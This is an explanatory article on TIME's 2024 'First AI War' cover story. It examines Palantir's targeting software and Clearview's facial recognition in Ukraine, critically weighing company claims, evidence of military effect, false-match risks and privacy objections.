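# TIME's 2024 cover story on Ukraine as a testing ground for military AI

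## What the story reported and how

"How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab" is an article by Vera Bergengruen about the private companies that supplied software to Ukraine's government after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The American magazine TIME published it online on 8 February 2024 and as the cover story of its 26 February print issue, with the cover line "The First AI War". The print article was headlined *The War Lab* (2024), and its subheading described President Volodymyr Zelensky's government as having helped turn the battlefields into a testing ground. A "war lab" here is a country at war where companies and armies test and improve military technology.

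Most of the article concerns Palantir Technologies, an American company whose software combines data from many sources so that analysts can search and act on it in one place. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel co-founded it, the CIA's investment arm invested early, and its customers came to include the FBI, the US immigration authorities and the Department of Defense. In 2016 it sued the US Army over the Army's plan to develop its own intelligence platform. It won, and later supplied part of that system, according to C4ISRNET's *Palantir's Karp is first Western CEO to visit Zelenskyy amid invasion* (2022). Palantir also worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have AI pick out objects in surveillance footage.

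Clearview AI, the other company that Bergengruen singled out, sells face search software. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software compares it with every face in a database that Clearview built by copying billions of pictures from the public internet. Bergengruen had reported in November 2023, in *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, that Clearview was founded in 2017 and that Thiel was also one of its backers. Several European countries had by then deemed the company's practices illegal. More than 1,500 Ukrainian officials were using its tool.

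### Karp's visit and what each side wanted

On 1 June 2022 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, walked across the Polish border into Ukraine with five colleagues, and armed guards drove them to Kyiv. The next day he met Zelensky in the bunker of the presidential palace. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, was also there. Karp said he was ready to open an office in Kyiv and to deploy Palantir's data and AI software in Ukraine's defence.

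The office of the President of Ukraine (2022) recorded the meeting in a notice published that day, so this part of the story does not depend on what the participants remembered more than a year later. The notice also mentions the offer of an office and a plan to develop products jointly with Ukrainian specialists, and it quotes Zelensky as saying that no other chief executive of a large Western corporation had come to Kyiv since the invasion. When Karp returned in May 2026, the president's office narrowed this claim in *President Met with CEO of Palantir* (2026), describing him as the first head of a major Western technology company to come.

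Accounts differ on when Palantir began work in Ukraine. Bergengruen put it in the summer of 2022, after the meeting. Bloomberg's *Palantir Signs on For Reconstruction Work in War-Torn Ukraine* (2023) reported that the company set up operations a few weeks into the war and that officials first used its software to resettle refugees in Britain, Lithuania and Poland. The presidential notice mentions "further cooperation", which fits Bloomberg's timeline slightly better, though the phrase may just be standard diplomatic language.

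Karp told Bergengruen that Palantir went to Ukraine for a political reason, because its mission was to "defend the West" and frighten its enemies. He had used the phrase in a Palantir statement in April 2023, so it is best read as the company's usual account of itself. TIME also described more commercial motives. Palantir wanted to shed its reputation as a secretive contractor for spies. Amnesty International had accused it of playing down its responsibility for human rights, and said that its tools had helped government agencies find migrants for arrests and workplace raids. Ukraine offered a cause with wide sympathy in the West and a place to show buyers the products at work. Karp spoke openly about the appeal of that sympathy, saying "I kind of like being in a place where people like us" in *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, a 2026 interview published by UNITED24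 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

The second attraction appears to have benefited Palantir. In January 2024 Israel's defence ministry agreed to use the company's technology for "war-related missions", and let it make the deal public. In the UK government's 2025 *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Karp described technology in a British defence deal as "honed on the battlefield in Ukraine" and put the investment at up to £750 million. Palantir plainly thought Ukraine's experience worth advertising, but neither government has shown that it decided the purchase.

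Fedorov's aims changed as the war went on. When Bergengruen first interviewed him in March 2022, he spoke from a darkened bunker, and his staff were using Twitter to shame large technology companies into blocking their services in Russia. The government took whatever anyone offered. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," his deputy, Alex Bornyakov, told TIME. By that summer the two men had settled on a longer-term plan to build a technology industry, modeled on Israel's, that would help win the war and support the economy afterwards. Ukraine already had some 300,000 technology workers, many of whom had worked for American companies before the war.

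Ukrainian officials first pitched the idea to foreign investors at a recovery conference in Lugano, Switzerland, in July 2022. The government followed with tax breaks for defence companies and "trade missions" to cities from San Francisco to Dubai. "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," Fedorov told Bergengruen, arguing that only Ukraine could offer tests in real conditions. The online headline's focus on tech giants understates how deliberately the Ukrainian government sought this role. The government also became more selective over time. A senior Palantir executive described officials' newer attitude as "you're lucky to be here", and the government began to keep valuable battlefield data for its own defence industry.

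Fedorov promoted, but he also expressed doubts. In May 2023 he told Bloomberg that AI was still "in its fledgling state" and that some of the products vendors had shown him looked like "R&D projects". He said Ukraine did not accept every offer.

### Who paid

TIME reported that Ukraine paid Palantir nothing for its tools and services, as Bloomberg had in May 2023. TIME alone reported that Palantir's recent earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars to offset the company's spending. Bergengruen did not name the countries or specify the period. Without Palantir's total costs, readers cannot tell from the story how much of the supply the company donated and how much allied taxpayers funded.

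Palantir had offered free services elsewhere to gain a commercial foothold. In 2022 it took on a British government contract for Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, at no charge. Within two years the price was above £10 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *Palantir's UK troubles expose the limits of free tech deals*. The housing ministry later moved the work in-house and said that this had saved millions. Gareth Rhys Williams, then the British government's chief commercial officer, had said publicly in 2023 that offering free services to gain such a foothold went against the principles of public procurement. The British case weakens any inference from the missing price that Palantir's motive in Ukraine was purely charitable, though it is no evidence that Kyiv was ever billed. Bergengruen did not infer a purely charitable motive. She wrote that the company's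 reasons had little to do with short-term profit.

### Mines, schools and war crimes

More than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products when the story appeared, several of them for work far from the front. Yulia Svyrydenko, the economy minister, showed Bergengruen software that combines dozens of data streams previously held by separate bodies and helps decide where clearing mines would do the most good. Her ministry aimed to return 80% of contaminated land to economic use within ten years.

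The Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Automation of demining processes and the use of AI* (2024) describes the method in more detail. Some of the data, such as the economic value of farmland, change slowly, while survey results, the state of the equipment and the location of disposal teams need regular updating. An AI assistant uses all these data to recommend either newer methods, such as drones, or traditional clearance for a given area. The planning tool was still on trial when Bergengruen saw it. The ministry presented the platform as a pilot on 11–12 October 2023, the month of her visit, and announced a partnership agreement with Palantir only in March 2024.

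The schools software was at a similar stage. Dmytro Zavgorodnii, an official at the education ministry, showed her maps of schools with air-raid alerts, power cuts and road conditions, and estimates of how long pupils would need to reach a shelter with wi-fi. "It's like a superpower," he said. The formal agreement came seven weeks after the story. It covered an initial 12 months and aimed to give 300,000 more pupils safe access to a school, according to TMCnet's *Ministry of Education and Science of Ukraine and Palantir Partner* (2024).

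In April 2023 Palantir said it was working with Ukraine's prosecutor general's office to help investigators across Europe pool and process evidence, as Reuters' *Data company Palantir to help Ukraine prosecute alleged Russian war crimes* (2023) reported. Andriy Kostin, who headed that office, told Bergengruen that his staff used the software to link alleged crimes to satellite images, troop movements, and photographs and videos that Ukrainians had posted online. TIME's article gives no number of cases in which this made a difference.

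### Other companies, investors and Brave1

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, defended Ukrainian networks against Russian cyberattacks, moved government data to the cloud and kept the country online. TIME put their commitments at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of this was ordinary commercial infrastructure used in wartime rather than the "military AI" in the print subheading.

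Investors came for returns as well as out of sympathy. John Frankel, a founding partner of the Blue and Yellow Heritage Fund, which Silicon Valley investors had set up to back Ukrainian startups, said it was "not a charity". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and other foreign investors put more than $10 million into D3, a Kyiv accelerator for military startups. The Turkish drone maker Baykar invested nearly $100 million in a research and manufacturing centre, and the German drone maker Quantum Systems announced a research centre of its own. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in Ukrainian startups and would benefit from demand for their products, told Bergengruen that buyers at a European defence conference would not look at a product unless it had "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it.

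By early 2023 Fedorov's ministry was receiving more pitches than it could handle. The government responded with Brave1, a platform where companies and individuals propose defence technology and get it tested. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy, four ministries, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council set it up and presented it on 26 April 2023.

Bergengruen reported more than 1,145 submissions, hundreds of which were being tested on the battlefield. Both figures came from Fedorov's office. A submission is only a proposal. *Ukraine's Defence Tech cluster invests $225,000 in 15 projects for Ukraine's army* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) reported that 200 of Brave1's 412 submissions had passed military review by September 2023. The 15 funded projects shared $225,000, an average of $15,000 each.

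By the end of 2025, the platform had grown to nearly 4,900 registered developments and had issued more than 2.6 billion hryvnias in grants, ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reported. The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state audit body, concluded that the grants had a practical effect on the battlefield. That conclusion carries more weight than the number of submissions, but it covers drones, radios and jamming equipment together and does not isolate AI.

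### How Bergengruen reported it

Much of Bergengruen's access came through the people she was writing about. In October 2023 she met a London-based Palantir employee at Kraków airport, and they travelled to the border in a convoy of two armoured cars. In a Kyiv co-working space, one of the company's Ukrainian engineers showed her how the software searches battlefield data. Another employee spoke under a pseudonym for security reasons. More than a dozen Ukrainian officials gave her demonstrations, and she interviewed executives from Palantir and Clearview.

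Bergengruen also sought out people with less to gain. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University warned that the tools could spread to adversaries, and other outside specialists discussed the power private companies were acquiring. Bergengruen quoted Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who had told a conference in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". She reported that Ukraine's counteroffensive had stalled. She also quoted Jacob Helberg, who called Palantir "the AI arms dealer of the 21st century", and disclosed that he advised Karp.

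Reporting of this kind is good evidence of who used which tools, because named ministers opened the software on their own screens and official notices from before and after publication match what they said. It is also good evidence of the reasons each side gave for the partnership. It can show very little about how well the tools worked, because the person giving a demonstration picks the data and the task. The article gives no error rates and no comparison with units and districts that did without the software, so readers can't tell from it whether the software made strikes more accurate or cleared fields sooner.

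Bergengruen mostly attributed claims about Palantir's performance to the company. She credited Palantir with the statement that its models improve with each strike, and Karp with the claim that the company was behind most of the targeting in Ukraine. She sometimes went further in her own voice. "The progress has been striking," she wrote of Palantir's first year and a half, but the agencies and uses she then listed show only how widely the software had spread. The headline is also loose. "Tech giants" fits Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but Bergengruen had reported three months earlier that Clearview had 35 employees, and Palantir's local team in Kyiv numbered fewer than a dozen.

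Fedorov and Karp, the two men at the centre of the story, are now business partners. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, by then defence minister, in July 2026. On 1 September Fedorov announced a new defence company with Karp as its first investor, according to Defense News' *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor* (2026). Semafor's *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (2026) suggested that the venture could reduce goodwill towards Kyiv in Europe, because European governments now pay for most of Ukraine's support and had hoped to share in its military expertise. This is not evidence that Fedorov had a private stake in Palantir's success when Bergengruen interviewed him in 2023. He did have a public stake as a minister, because he was promoting Ukraine to investors as a proving ground, so his praise for what companies achieved there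 needs support from someone without that interest.

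## AI-assisted targeting and Palantir's share in it

Targeting is the military process of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then checking the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Armies want it to be short because a gun that has just fired may move before anyone can shoot back. According to DW, the purpose of Maven, the Pentagon software mentioned above, is to shorten the kill chain. Maven provided data for numerous airstrikes during the war against Iran.

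Palantir's tools in TIME's story are decision-support software, which gathers data and proposes options while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and strikes targets without a person approving each strike. Both can use the same technology. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has an AI model that marks Russian vehicles in drone video, and that the ministry plans to install it on the drones. Once on board, the model could still leave the choice of target to a pilot or choose the target itself.

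Karp's description of human control is looser than the definition of decision support. He told UNITED24 Media in May 2026 that people must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". In TIME's account, officers order the strikes. Being able to stop a strike gives a person less control than that, because the strike goes ahead if they do nothing.

### From sensor to strike

The process Bergengruen described begins with raw intelligence from drones, satellites and Ukrainians on the ground. It also uses radar that works through clouds and thermal images that show troop movements and artillery fire. Until recently, she wrote, analysing this much material would have taken hundreds of people.

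Palantir trained Ukrainian officials to use MetaConstellation, which uses commercial data such as satellite imagery to show a battle area in near real time. Palantir's software then adds other commercial data and classified government data, some of it from Ukraine's allies. Combining sources helps because one is rarely enough to identify an object. For example, a thermal image may show a warm vehicle under trees without showing whose it is, and a villager who doesn't know its exact position may know who it belongs to.

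The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Gotham, Palantir's best-known military product, as gathering data from satellites, sensors, radar, bank transactions and social media, then identifying links between events, objects and people. Palantir markets Gotham as an "AI-powered kill chain".

Combining sources can also spread mistakes. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) warn that users' emotions and experiences affect what they post on social media, and that systems analysing these posts estimate probabilities rather than establish causes. If three people repeat one mistaken sighting, software that treats their posts as separate evidence will overestimate the chance that the sighting is correct.

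AI models present officers with what Bergengruen called the most effective options for striking enemy positions. An officer decides whether to strike, or passes the position to a commander on the ground. The result then goes back into the system, and the models improve with each strike, according to Palantir.

The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, because Bergengruen saw the software at work. Nobody showed her a test of the options it proposed, and Palantir is the only source for the claim that the models improve.

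That claim is also vague. Engineers may retrain a model on the results of strikes so that it recognises more tanks or mistakes fewer decoys for real ones. Or the model may stay unchanged while newer data is added to the map it uses, which would also improve its suggestions. Error rates from before and after a period of use would show whether the model had learned anything.

### "Most of the targeting"

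At an event Palantir hosted in Palo Alto in February 2023, Karp said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", as Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters. A spokesperson gave tanks and artillery as examples of the targets. Neither gave a number or explained what "responsible" covered. Fedorov had been more modest at a Palantir event in Davos the month before, saying that Ukraine compiled information on enemy movements in a system "such as Palantir's" and that the military then decided what to do.

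A year later Bergengruen quoted the same words. Her story brought the claim to a much larger audience but added no new evidence for it, and in December 2025 Bienvenue and colleagues still described independent verification of it as limited.

The claim can mean at least three different things. Suppose that Ukraine carries out 100 strikes (all the figures here are invented):

- **Palantir's software handled data for most strikes.** This counts every strike where some information about the target passed through the software, even a satellite image that an officer only glanced at. Say there are 80.
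- **The software found most targets first.** In 55 of those 80 cases a drone crew had already spotted the target, and the software only stored or confirmed the sighting. That leaves 25.
- **Most strikes would not have happened without it.** Drone crews would soon have found 17 of those 25 targets anyway, which leaves 8. Another 4 strikes hit targets that crews had found themselves, but only because the software identified a gun within range in time. The total is 12.

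Karp's sentence is true only if he meant the 80, not the 25 or the 12. The real figures may lie much closer together. But evidence that Palantir's software handled data for most strikes would not show that it found most of the targets, or that the strikes depended on it. "Responsible for" ordinarily suggests that the strikes depended on the software, which is the hardest reading to prove because it requires knowing what Ukrainian units would have done without it.

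It also matters which strikes Karp was counting. Palantir could have been involved in a large share of the strikes on tanks and artillery in early 2023 but had little to do with attacks on infantry. That share also might not hold for a later year, when small drones did far more of the killing.

By May 2026 Karp was describing Palantir's role differently. He told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainians had built one of the world's most important targeting systems, and that "parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them". He said he had to be "very careful" in discussing Palantir's exact role, but still claimed a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition", according to Litnarovych (2026), in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*. The change from "most" to "a lot" is not quite a retraction, since Ukrainians could have built most of the system and still used Palantir's parts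 of it in most strikes.

Karp went further in an interview with the German newspaper Bild after the same trip. He said Ukrainians wrote and controlled almost all the code for air defence and targeting, and "we have no access", as quoted in Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts*.

Claiming a large role at a company event in California advertised the product. In Germany, where officials worried about depending on an American supplier, Karp had reason to play down Palantir's control. The Bild interview is therefore weak evidence that Palantir's part was small. But if Karp really cannot see what Ukrainian forces do with the software, he cannot know what share of their strikes it contributes to. Palantir's claim that its models improve with each strike is also harder to understand, unless the Ukrainians retrain the models themselves or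 the company had more access in 2023.

### Delta and the war near the front

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began developing Delta, the system Karp was praising, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, and by August 2024 the armed forces, the National Guard, the border guards and the police had officially adopted it, according to CSIS. A year later Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said he had signed a decree to introduce Delta at every level of the armed forces. Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* that it would become "the only source for all data exchange".

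Delta now covers most of the kill chain. Soldiers add enemy positions to the map from phones, tablets and laptops. Each entry includes a classification, an image and details of its source, so that someone planning a strike can contact whoever reported the position. The Vezha application lets drone crews, artillery and command centres watch the same live video, and Mission Control schedules drone flights so that units do not jam one another. Avengers, the ministry's own AI platform, searches the video for military equipment. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces a week.

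Palantir is not the only source of AI for Ukrainian targeting. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's command for developing new capabilities, is also helping to build into Delta a model that looks for patterns in Russian military movement.

The ministry has published one of the few accuracy figures for any of these tools. RBC-Ukraine reported in October 2025 that automatic recognition of equipment in Delta "reaches 70%" accuracy and takes 2.2 seconds on average. It is not clear what the percentage measures. If it is the share of alerts that are correct, three in ten alerts are false and an analyst has to catch them. If it is the share of vehicles that the software detects, the software misses three in ten. Either way, a person has a practical reason to check the result, apart from any legal one.

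Troops logged 200,218 strikes in Delta in June 2026, almost double the 105,798 logged in January, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). The total covers drone strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, and includes enemy drones shot down. Some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping. Units earn points for confirmed strikes, which gives them a reason to log every one, and digital records replaced paper reports on drone missions early in the year.

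These figures do not measure Palantir's share. A strike recorded in Delta may have hit a target that was found another way, and information from Palantir's software may have reached the crew by another route. But drone crews near the front can find targets with their own cameras and share them through a Ukrainian system, so it seems unlikely that most targets in 2026 were first found with Palantir's software. Karp's claim was more plausible in February 2023. Ukraine relied more on artillery then, Delta had not yet become the armed forces' standard system, and, as Bienvenue and colleagues note, Ukraine had entered the war without adequate intelligence software of its own.

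Nobody appears to have published an independent field study of which software Ukrainian units use. The closest substitute is a Ministry of Defence survey, cited by CSIS, which found that Delta was among the three most-used combat systems, along with Kropyva, a battle-management system first popular with artillery units. The ministry runs Delta, so it was surveying use of its own product. The result also does not show how many targets each system found, and Palantir's tools could still be widely used at headquarters.

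### Long-range strikes and Marichka

Palantir's role is clearer in attacks deep inside Russia. Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* summarises a CNN report of 31 May 2026 from inside a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The unit plans these attacks with PRISMA, a Palantir platform that shows battlefield data and flight paths together.

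PRISMA collects data on the routes earlier waves of drones flew, where Russian forces intercepted them, and which areas radar covered. It looks for gaps in the air defences and calculates other routes for later drones. Operators can also change flight plans during a mission. PRISMA is the clearest public example of results feeding back into Palantir's software, though it could be using only new data, without any model learning from the strikes.

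Fedorov, then defence minister, confirmed the general point that month. Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* reports that he listed planning deep strikes, analysing air attacks and processing large volumes of intelligence among Palantir's roles. This part of Palantir's work is much better supported than the claim about "most of the targeting", because both a minister's statement and a reporter's visit back it.

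The work is also different because refineries and air bases do not move, so getting a drone through to them is harder than finding them. If drones get through because of PRISMA's routes, some of these strikes would have failed without Palantir. Those strikes could matter a great deal to the war even if they are a small fraction of the strikes that Delta records each month.

Outsiders can easily credit the wrong software for an attack. CSIS cited two attacks in 2024, on a refinery about 900 miles from Ukraine and an air base about 1,200 miles away, as signs that Ukraine was developing its own system to support such operations. Without the planning records, outsiders can't tell how much Palantir contributed to either attack.

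Ukraine is also trying to build its own planning software for higher headquarters. On 22 July 2026 the Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented Marichka, a system similar to ChatGPT but closed to outsiders. It is meant to gather information, calculate the balance of forces, offer a commander several options and model how each might turn out, but people would still make the final decision. Yuriy Kliat, the institute's head, said that brigade headquarters and the levels above them need 6 to 12 hours to decide on a combat action, and that Marichka could cut this to minutes, according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026).

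Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, presented Marichka as a challenge to Palantir in the one layer that the company "still owns". Marichka was not yet ready to replace any existing system. It was a pilot built from open-source information, and the institute was testing it on training data with no classified material. Its developers hope it will cut the work from hours to minutes, but they have not yet shown this in a working headquarters. Still, the project suggests that Ukraine wants to own this kind of planning software, as it does Delta.

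### The dispute over military effect

Software can be used in many strikes without changing a war much. Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon official who said that "the tech bros" weren't helping much, also said "we're not fighting in Ukraine with Silicon Valley right now" and predicted that the companies would try to take credit anyway. His job was to buy weapons for the American military, so he had reason to think first about the supply of hardware. Conditions at the front partly supported his view. When Bergengruen wrote, the two sides were fighting a war of attrition, largely with artillery and tanks, and finding targets sooner doesn't help much when an artillery battery has run out of shells.

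Ukrainian officials and their company partners replied that they were building a war lab for the future. Karp said Palantir could do things on the battlefield that it could not do "in a domestic context".

The reply doesn't really answer LaPlante, who was talking about what was helping Ukraine at the time. He could be right about that even if Ukraine is an excellent place to develop technology for later wars. The reply also fits awkwardly with Karp's claim about targeting, which was about the current war. If Palantir's software was behind most of Ukraine's targeting, the stalemate suggests that better targeting was not enough to break it.

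Ukraine might have lost more ground without the software, so the stalemate does not prove that the software achieved nothing. The strike totals for 2026 do not show whether it helped, because more drones, more complete reporting and better software could each have contributed to the rise, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published no breakdown that would separate them. The ministry probably has the data to do so, since Delta records each unit's results. It could compare similar units that received a tool at different times and see whether the earlier group began to hit more targets first.

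## Facial recognition of soldiers and civilians

Ukrainian officers use Palantir's software mainly to plan strikes. Officials use Clearview's software to identify prisoners, dead soldiers and drivers at checkpoints from photographs. The software compares one photograph with a whole database, which is called a one-to-many face search.

### How the search works

*60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, describes facial recognition in two steps. An algorithm first turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers for features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw. It then compares this vector with those in the database. Two photographs of the same person rarely give the same numbers, so the software scores how similar the vectors are and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold.

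Clearview shows the matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. The official usually gets the name from the linked page, so even a correct match can lead to the wrong name if the page is a fake profile or a friend's photo album.

Checking a face against an identity document is a much easier task. A traveller who hands over a passport has already said who they are, so the software only has to compare their face with the passport photograph.

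By its own count, Clearview had more than 30 billion images in April 2023, 40 billion that November, and over 60 billion by May 2025, though one person may appear in hundreds of them. About two billion images came from Russian sites such as the social network VKontakte, which is why the tool suited Ukraine. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Bergengruen that a state holds fingerprints and DNA for some of its own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies."

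Ton-That offered Ukraine free access and training in a letter sent days after the invasion. Lee Wolosky, a former US National Security Council official who advised Clearview, supplied the contact, according to The Record's *At war with facial recognition*. Ton-That showed the tool to defence officials over Zoom in early March 2022 and trained 85 members of the National Police two weeks later. He recalled that halfway through the training, one trainee shared a screen to show two dead Russian soldiers the trainee had already identified. Clearview was still not charging Ukraine in November 2023.

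### Why a huge database produces false matches

A false match is a result that links a photograph to the wrong person. The number to expect from one search is:

*expected false matches = images in the database × false-match rate per comparison*

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons (an invented rate). A passport check makes only one comparison, so a false match would almost never happen. But a search of 40 billion images would produce 40,000 false matches. If the right person appeared in five of the images, those five would be mixed in with the false matches.

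Clearview would need a false match rate below one in 40 billion to expect less than one false match per search. A stricter threshold lowers the rate but also makes the software miss more correct matches, especially when the photograph is blurred or the face is injured. The software can instead show only the few highest-scoring faces and let a person choose.

If someone's face is not in the database, any match the software returns is wrong. A bigger database is more likely to include the person's face, but at the same threshold it also produces more false matches, 60,000 instead of 40,000 if it grows to 60 billion images.

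Human checks are necessary, but comparing the two faces by eye is a weak check. The software has already picked out the most similar faces among billions, so a wrong candidate may look very convincing. A better check uses information that the software did not use, such as a hometown, a military unit or a tattoo. Ton-That told The Record that Clearview's training for Ukrainian officials included checking whether a tattoo matched one in an online photograph.

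### The 99.85% claim

Clearview says its algorithm identifies people with 99.85% accuracy. In Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That* (2023), the interviewer asked whether the software had ever misidentified anyone. Ton-That cited this figure and said that even when the first identification was wrong, the results still helped find the right person. He did not say how many errors there had been.

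The company has linked the percentage to picking the correct face out of 12 million photographs. That is the size of the police mugshot collection that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to test face search software. Clearview did well in NIST's 2021 tests, which is independent evidence that its algorithm is good.

But this kind of figure measures how often the software finds people who are in the database. NIST measures false matches separately, by searching for people who are not in it. Conditions in Ukraine were also much harder. Mugshots are posed and well lit, while Ukrainian officials uploaded grainy pictures from the messaging app Telegram and photographs of burned faces. In late 2023, Clearview's database was more than 3,000 times as large as a collection of 12 million. There appears to be no public independent test of the tool as Ukrainian officials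 used it.

### Naming the dead

Ukraine's interior ministry set up a searchable website of dead Russian soldiers whom Clearview had helped identify, with links to Russian social media so that families could find them. By 13 November 2023 the site listed more than 71,000 people. One purpose was to counter Russian denials of heavy losses. The digital ministry told The Record that it also wanted Russians to feel the toll of the war and families to know they could collect the bodies. BioEdge (2025) reported that Fedorov called this "a courtesy to the mothers", while a Kremlin spokesman said too many fakes were coming out of Ukraine.

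Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, called identifying the dead probably the least dangerous way to use the technology in war, according to Screenshot's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia*. Although a dead man can't be arrested because of a wrong match, the mistake can leave his family without news while another family is told that their living son is dead.

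Facial recognition may also be less effective on the dead, according to a US Department of Energy report cited in *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software*. BioEdge reports that the US military's medical examiners had not adopted it. Leonid Tymchenko, Ukraine's deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that the software could often identify soldiers with closed eyes or partly burned faces. He may well be right, but software that is often correct could still make many errors when a ministry uses it to name tens of thousands of people.

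### Checkpoints

Officials at checkpoints used Clearview to look for infiltrators travelling on false papers and to help people who had lost their documents. Ton-That told Ukrinform that the National Police had identified more than a thousand citizens without documents. These searches are safer because the person can give a name, which the officer can check against the search result.

Looking for infiltrators is riskier because nearly everyone at a checkpoint is innocent. Suppose that 10,000 people pass through, 10 of them are infiltrators, and the search wrongly links 1 in 100 of the others to a Russian soldier's profile. Officers would then have about 100 innocent suspects and at most 10 real ones. (These figures are also invented.)

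Soldiers may be armed and frightened, with only minutes to decide whether to act on a facial recognition match, and the person they are checking has no lawyer. Cahn warned that "a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths", Security Affairs reported. Ton-That raised a similar danger when he described someone being detained as a "Russian traitor" because of incorrect information. He said trained investigators should do the searches.

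### Militia members and collaborators

Prosecutors have more time to check a match. The Prosecutor's Office for Crimea had used photographs and other public material in war-crimes cases since 2014, but could not verify the identities of low-ranking members of the Crimean Self-Defense, a militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula. With Clearview, it quickly identified more than 70 of them, and the authorities could arrest them when they entered Ukrainian territory.

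A wrong match could put an innocent person in custody, though a defence lawyer could challenge the match. Even a correct match only identifies a person, so prosecutors still have to gather other evidence of what that person did. They used Palantir's software for this kind of work.

Ukrainian agencies also used facial recognition on people other than soldiers and militia members. The State Bureau of Investigation used Clearview to identify Ukrainian business owners who had kept working with Russian companies, and also used it in some drug cases unrelated to the war. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* reports that the border guard service said it had identified more than 10,000 people, including Russian military personnel, their accomplices and people who had taken children to Russia.

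### The abducted children

The Crimean prosecutors also searched for Ukrainian children whom Russians had taken from orphanages and shelters. Clearview had copied family photographs from Russian social media, and some of the children appeared in them. Igor Ponochovnyi, who heads the prosecutors' office, said his office had identified 198 missing children and their adoptive parents, and had confirmed that the children were in Russia or Russian-occupied territory. Bergengruen did not report how many of them had returned home.

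This is the strongest case for the tool, because a child renamed by a new family may have left no other trace. A looser match threshold also makes sense here, though it would be dangerous at a checkpoint. A missed match may mean that nobody finds the child, while investigators can check a wrong match and discard it.

### What the Ukrainian figures show

The more than 1,500 officials using Clearview worked in 18 Ukrainian agencies, according to Bergengruen's November 2023 article, which the cover story drew on. They had run at least 350,000 searches in 20 months, according to the company, and identified more than 230,000 people.

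TIME's November article describes the 230,000 people identified as Russian "soldiers and officials" who took part in the invasion. The cover story first describes them as "Russians on their soil as well as Ukrainian collaborators", which leaves it unclear whether the total includes the collaborators, and later describes them all as Russian soldiers. The difference matters because Ukrainian authorities can arrest a Ukrainian wrongly named as a collaborator much more easily than a soldier in the Russian army.

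The ratio of 230,000 people identified to 350,000 searches (66%) is not a success rate, because officials may have searched several times for one person, and one photograph of a unit may show a dozen faces. The company counted the searches, while the cover story attributes the number of people to Ukrainian officials. "Identified" may also mean only that someone accepted a result. The total averages nearly 400 people a day, which is consistent with Tymchenko's statement that his staff identified "hundreds" of Russians a day, but neither figure shows how many identifications were correct.

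Neither article gives a count of false matches. Even if a strict threshold and careful checks had limited wrong identifications to one in every 100 searches, 350,000 searches would have produced 3,500. The agencies should have records they could use for a count, because Clearview requires a case number and a type of crime before each search, and an administrator in each agency can review the searches. Ton-That presented these audits as a safeguard, but they are a limited one because each agency audits its own searches.

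### The privacy objection

Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv who advises Digital Security Lab Ukraine, objected to the database itself. She told Bergengruen that Clearview's supporters were trying to justify a breach of personal data "all around the globe" because it might be useful in an armed conflict. She also feared that the Ukrainian authorities could later use such services to persecute activists, or that Russian forces might gain access to them. Officials had been reluctant to answer questions about how they used the tool and how long they kept the data.

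Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, worried about what would happen after the fighting. He argued that governments at war always find reasons to expand such tools, and that "even if the invasion is over, there will always be the threat."

Clearview's supporters reply that the tool finds abducted children and suspected war criminals whom investigators might otherwise never identify. Ton-That added that the tool is not "total surveillance" because officials search after an event. His description fits a war-crimes investigation but not a checkpoint. It also does not answer Avdieieva's objection, because Clearview collects everyone's face before any search.

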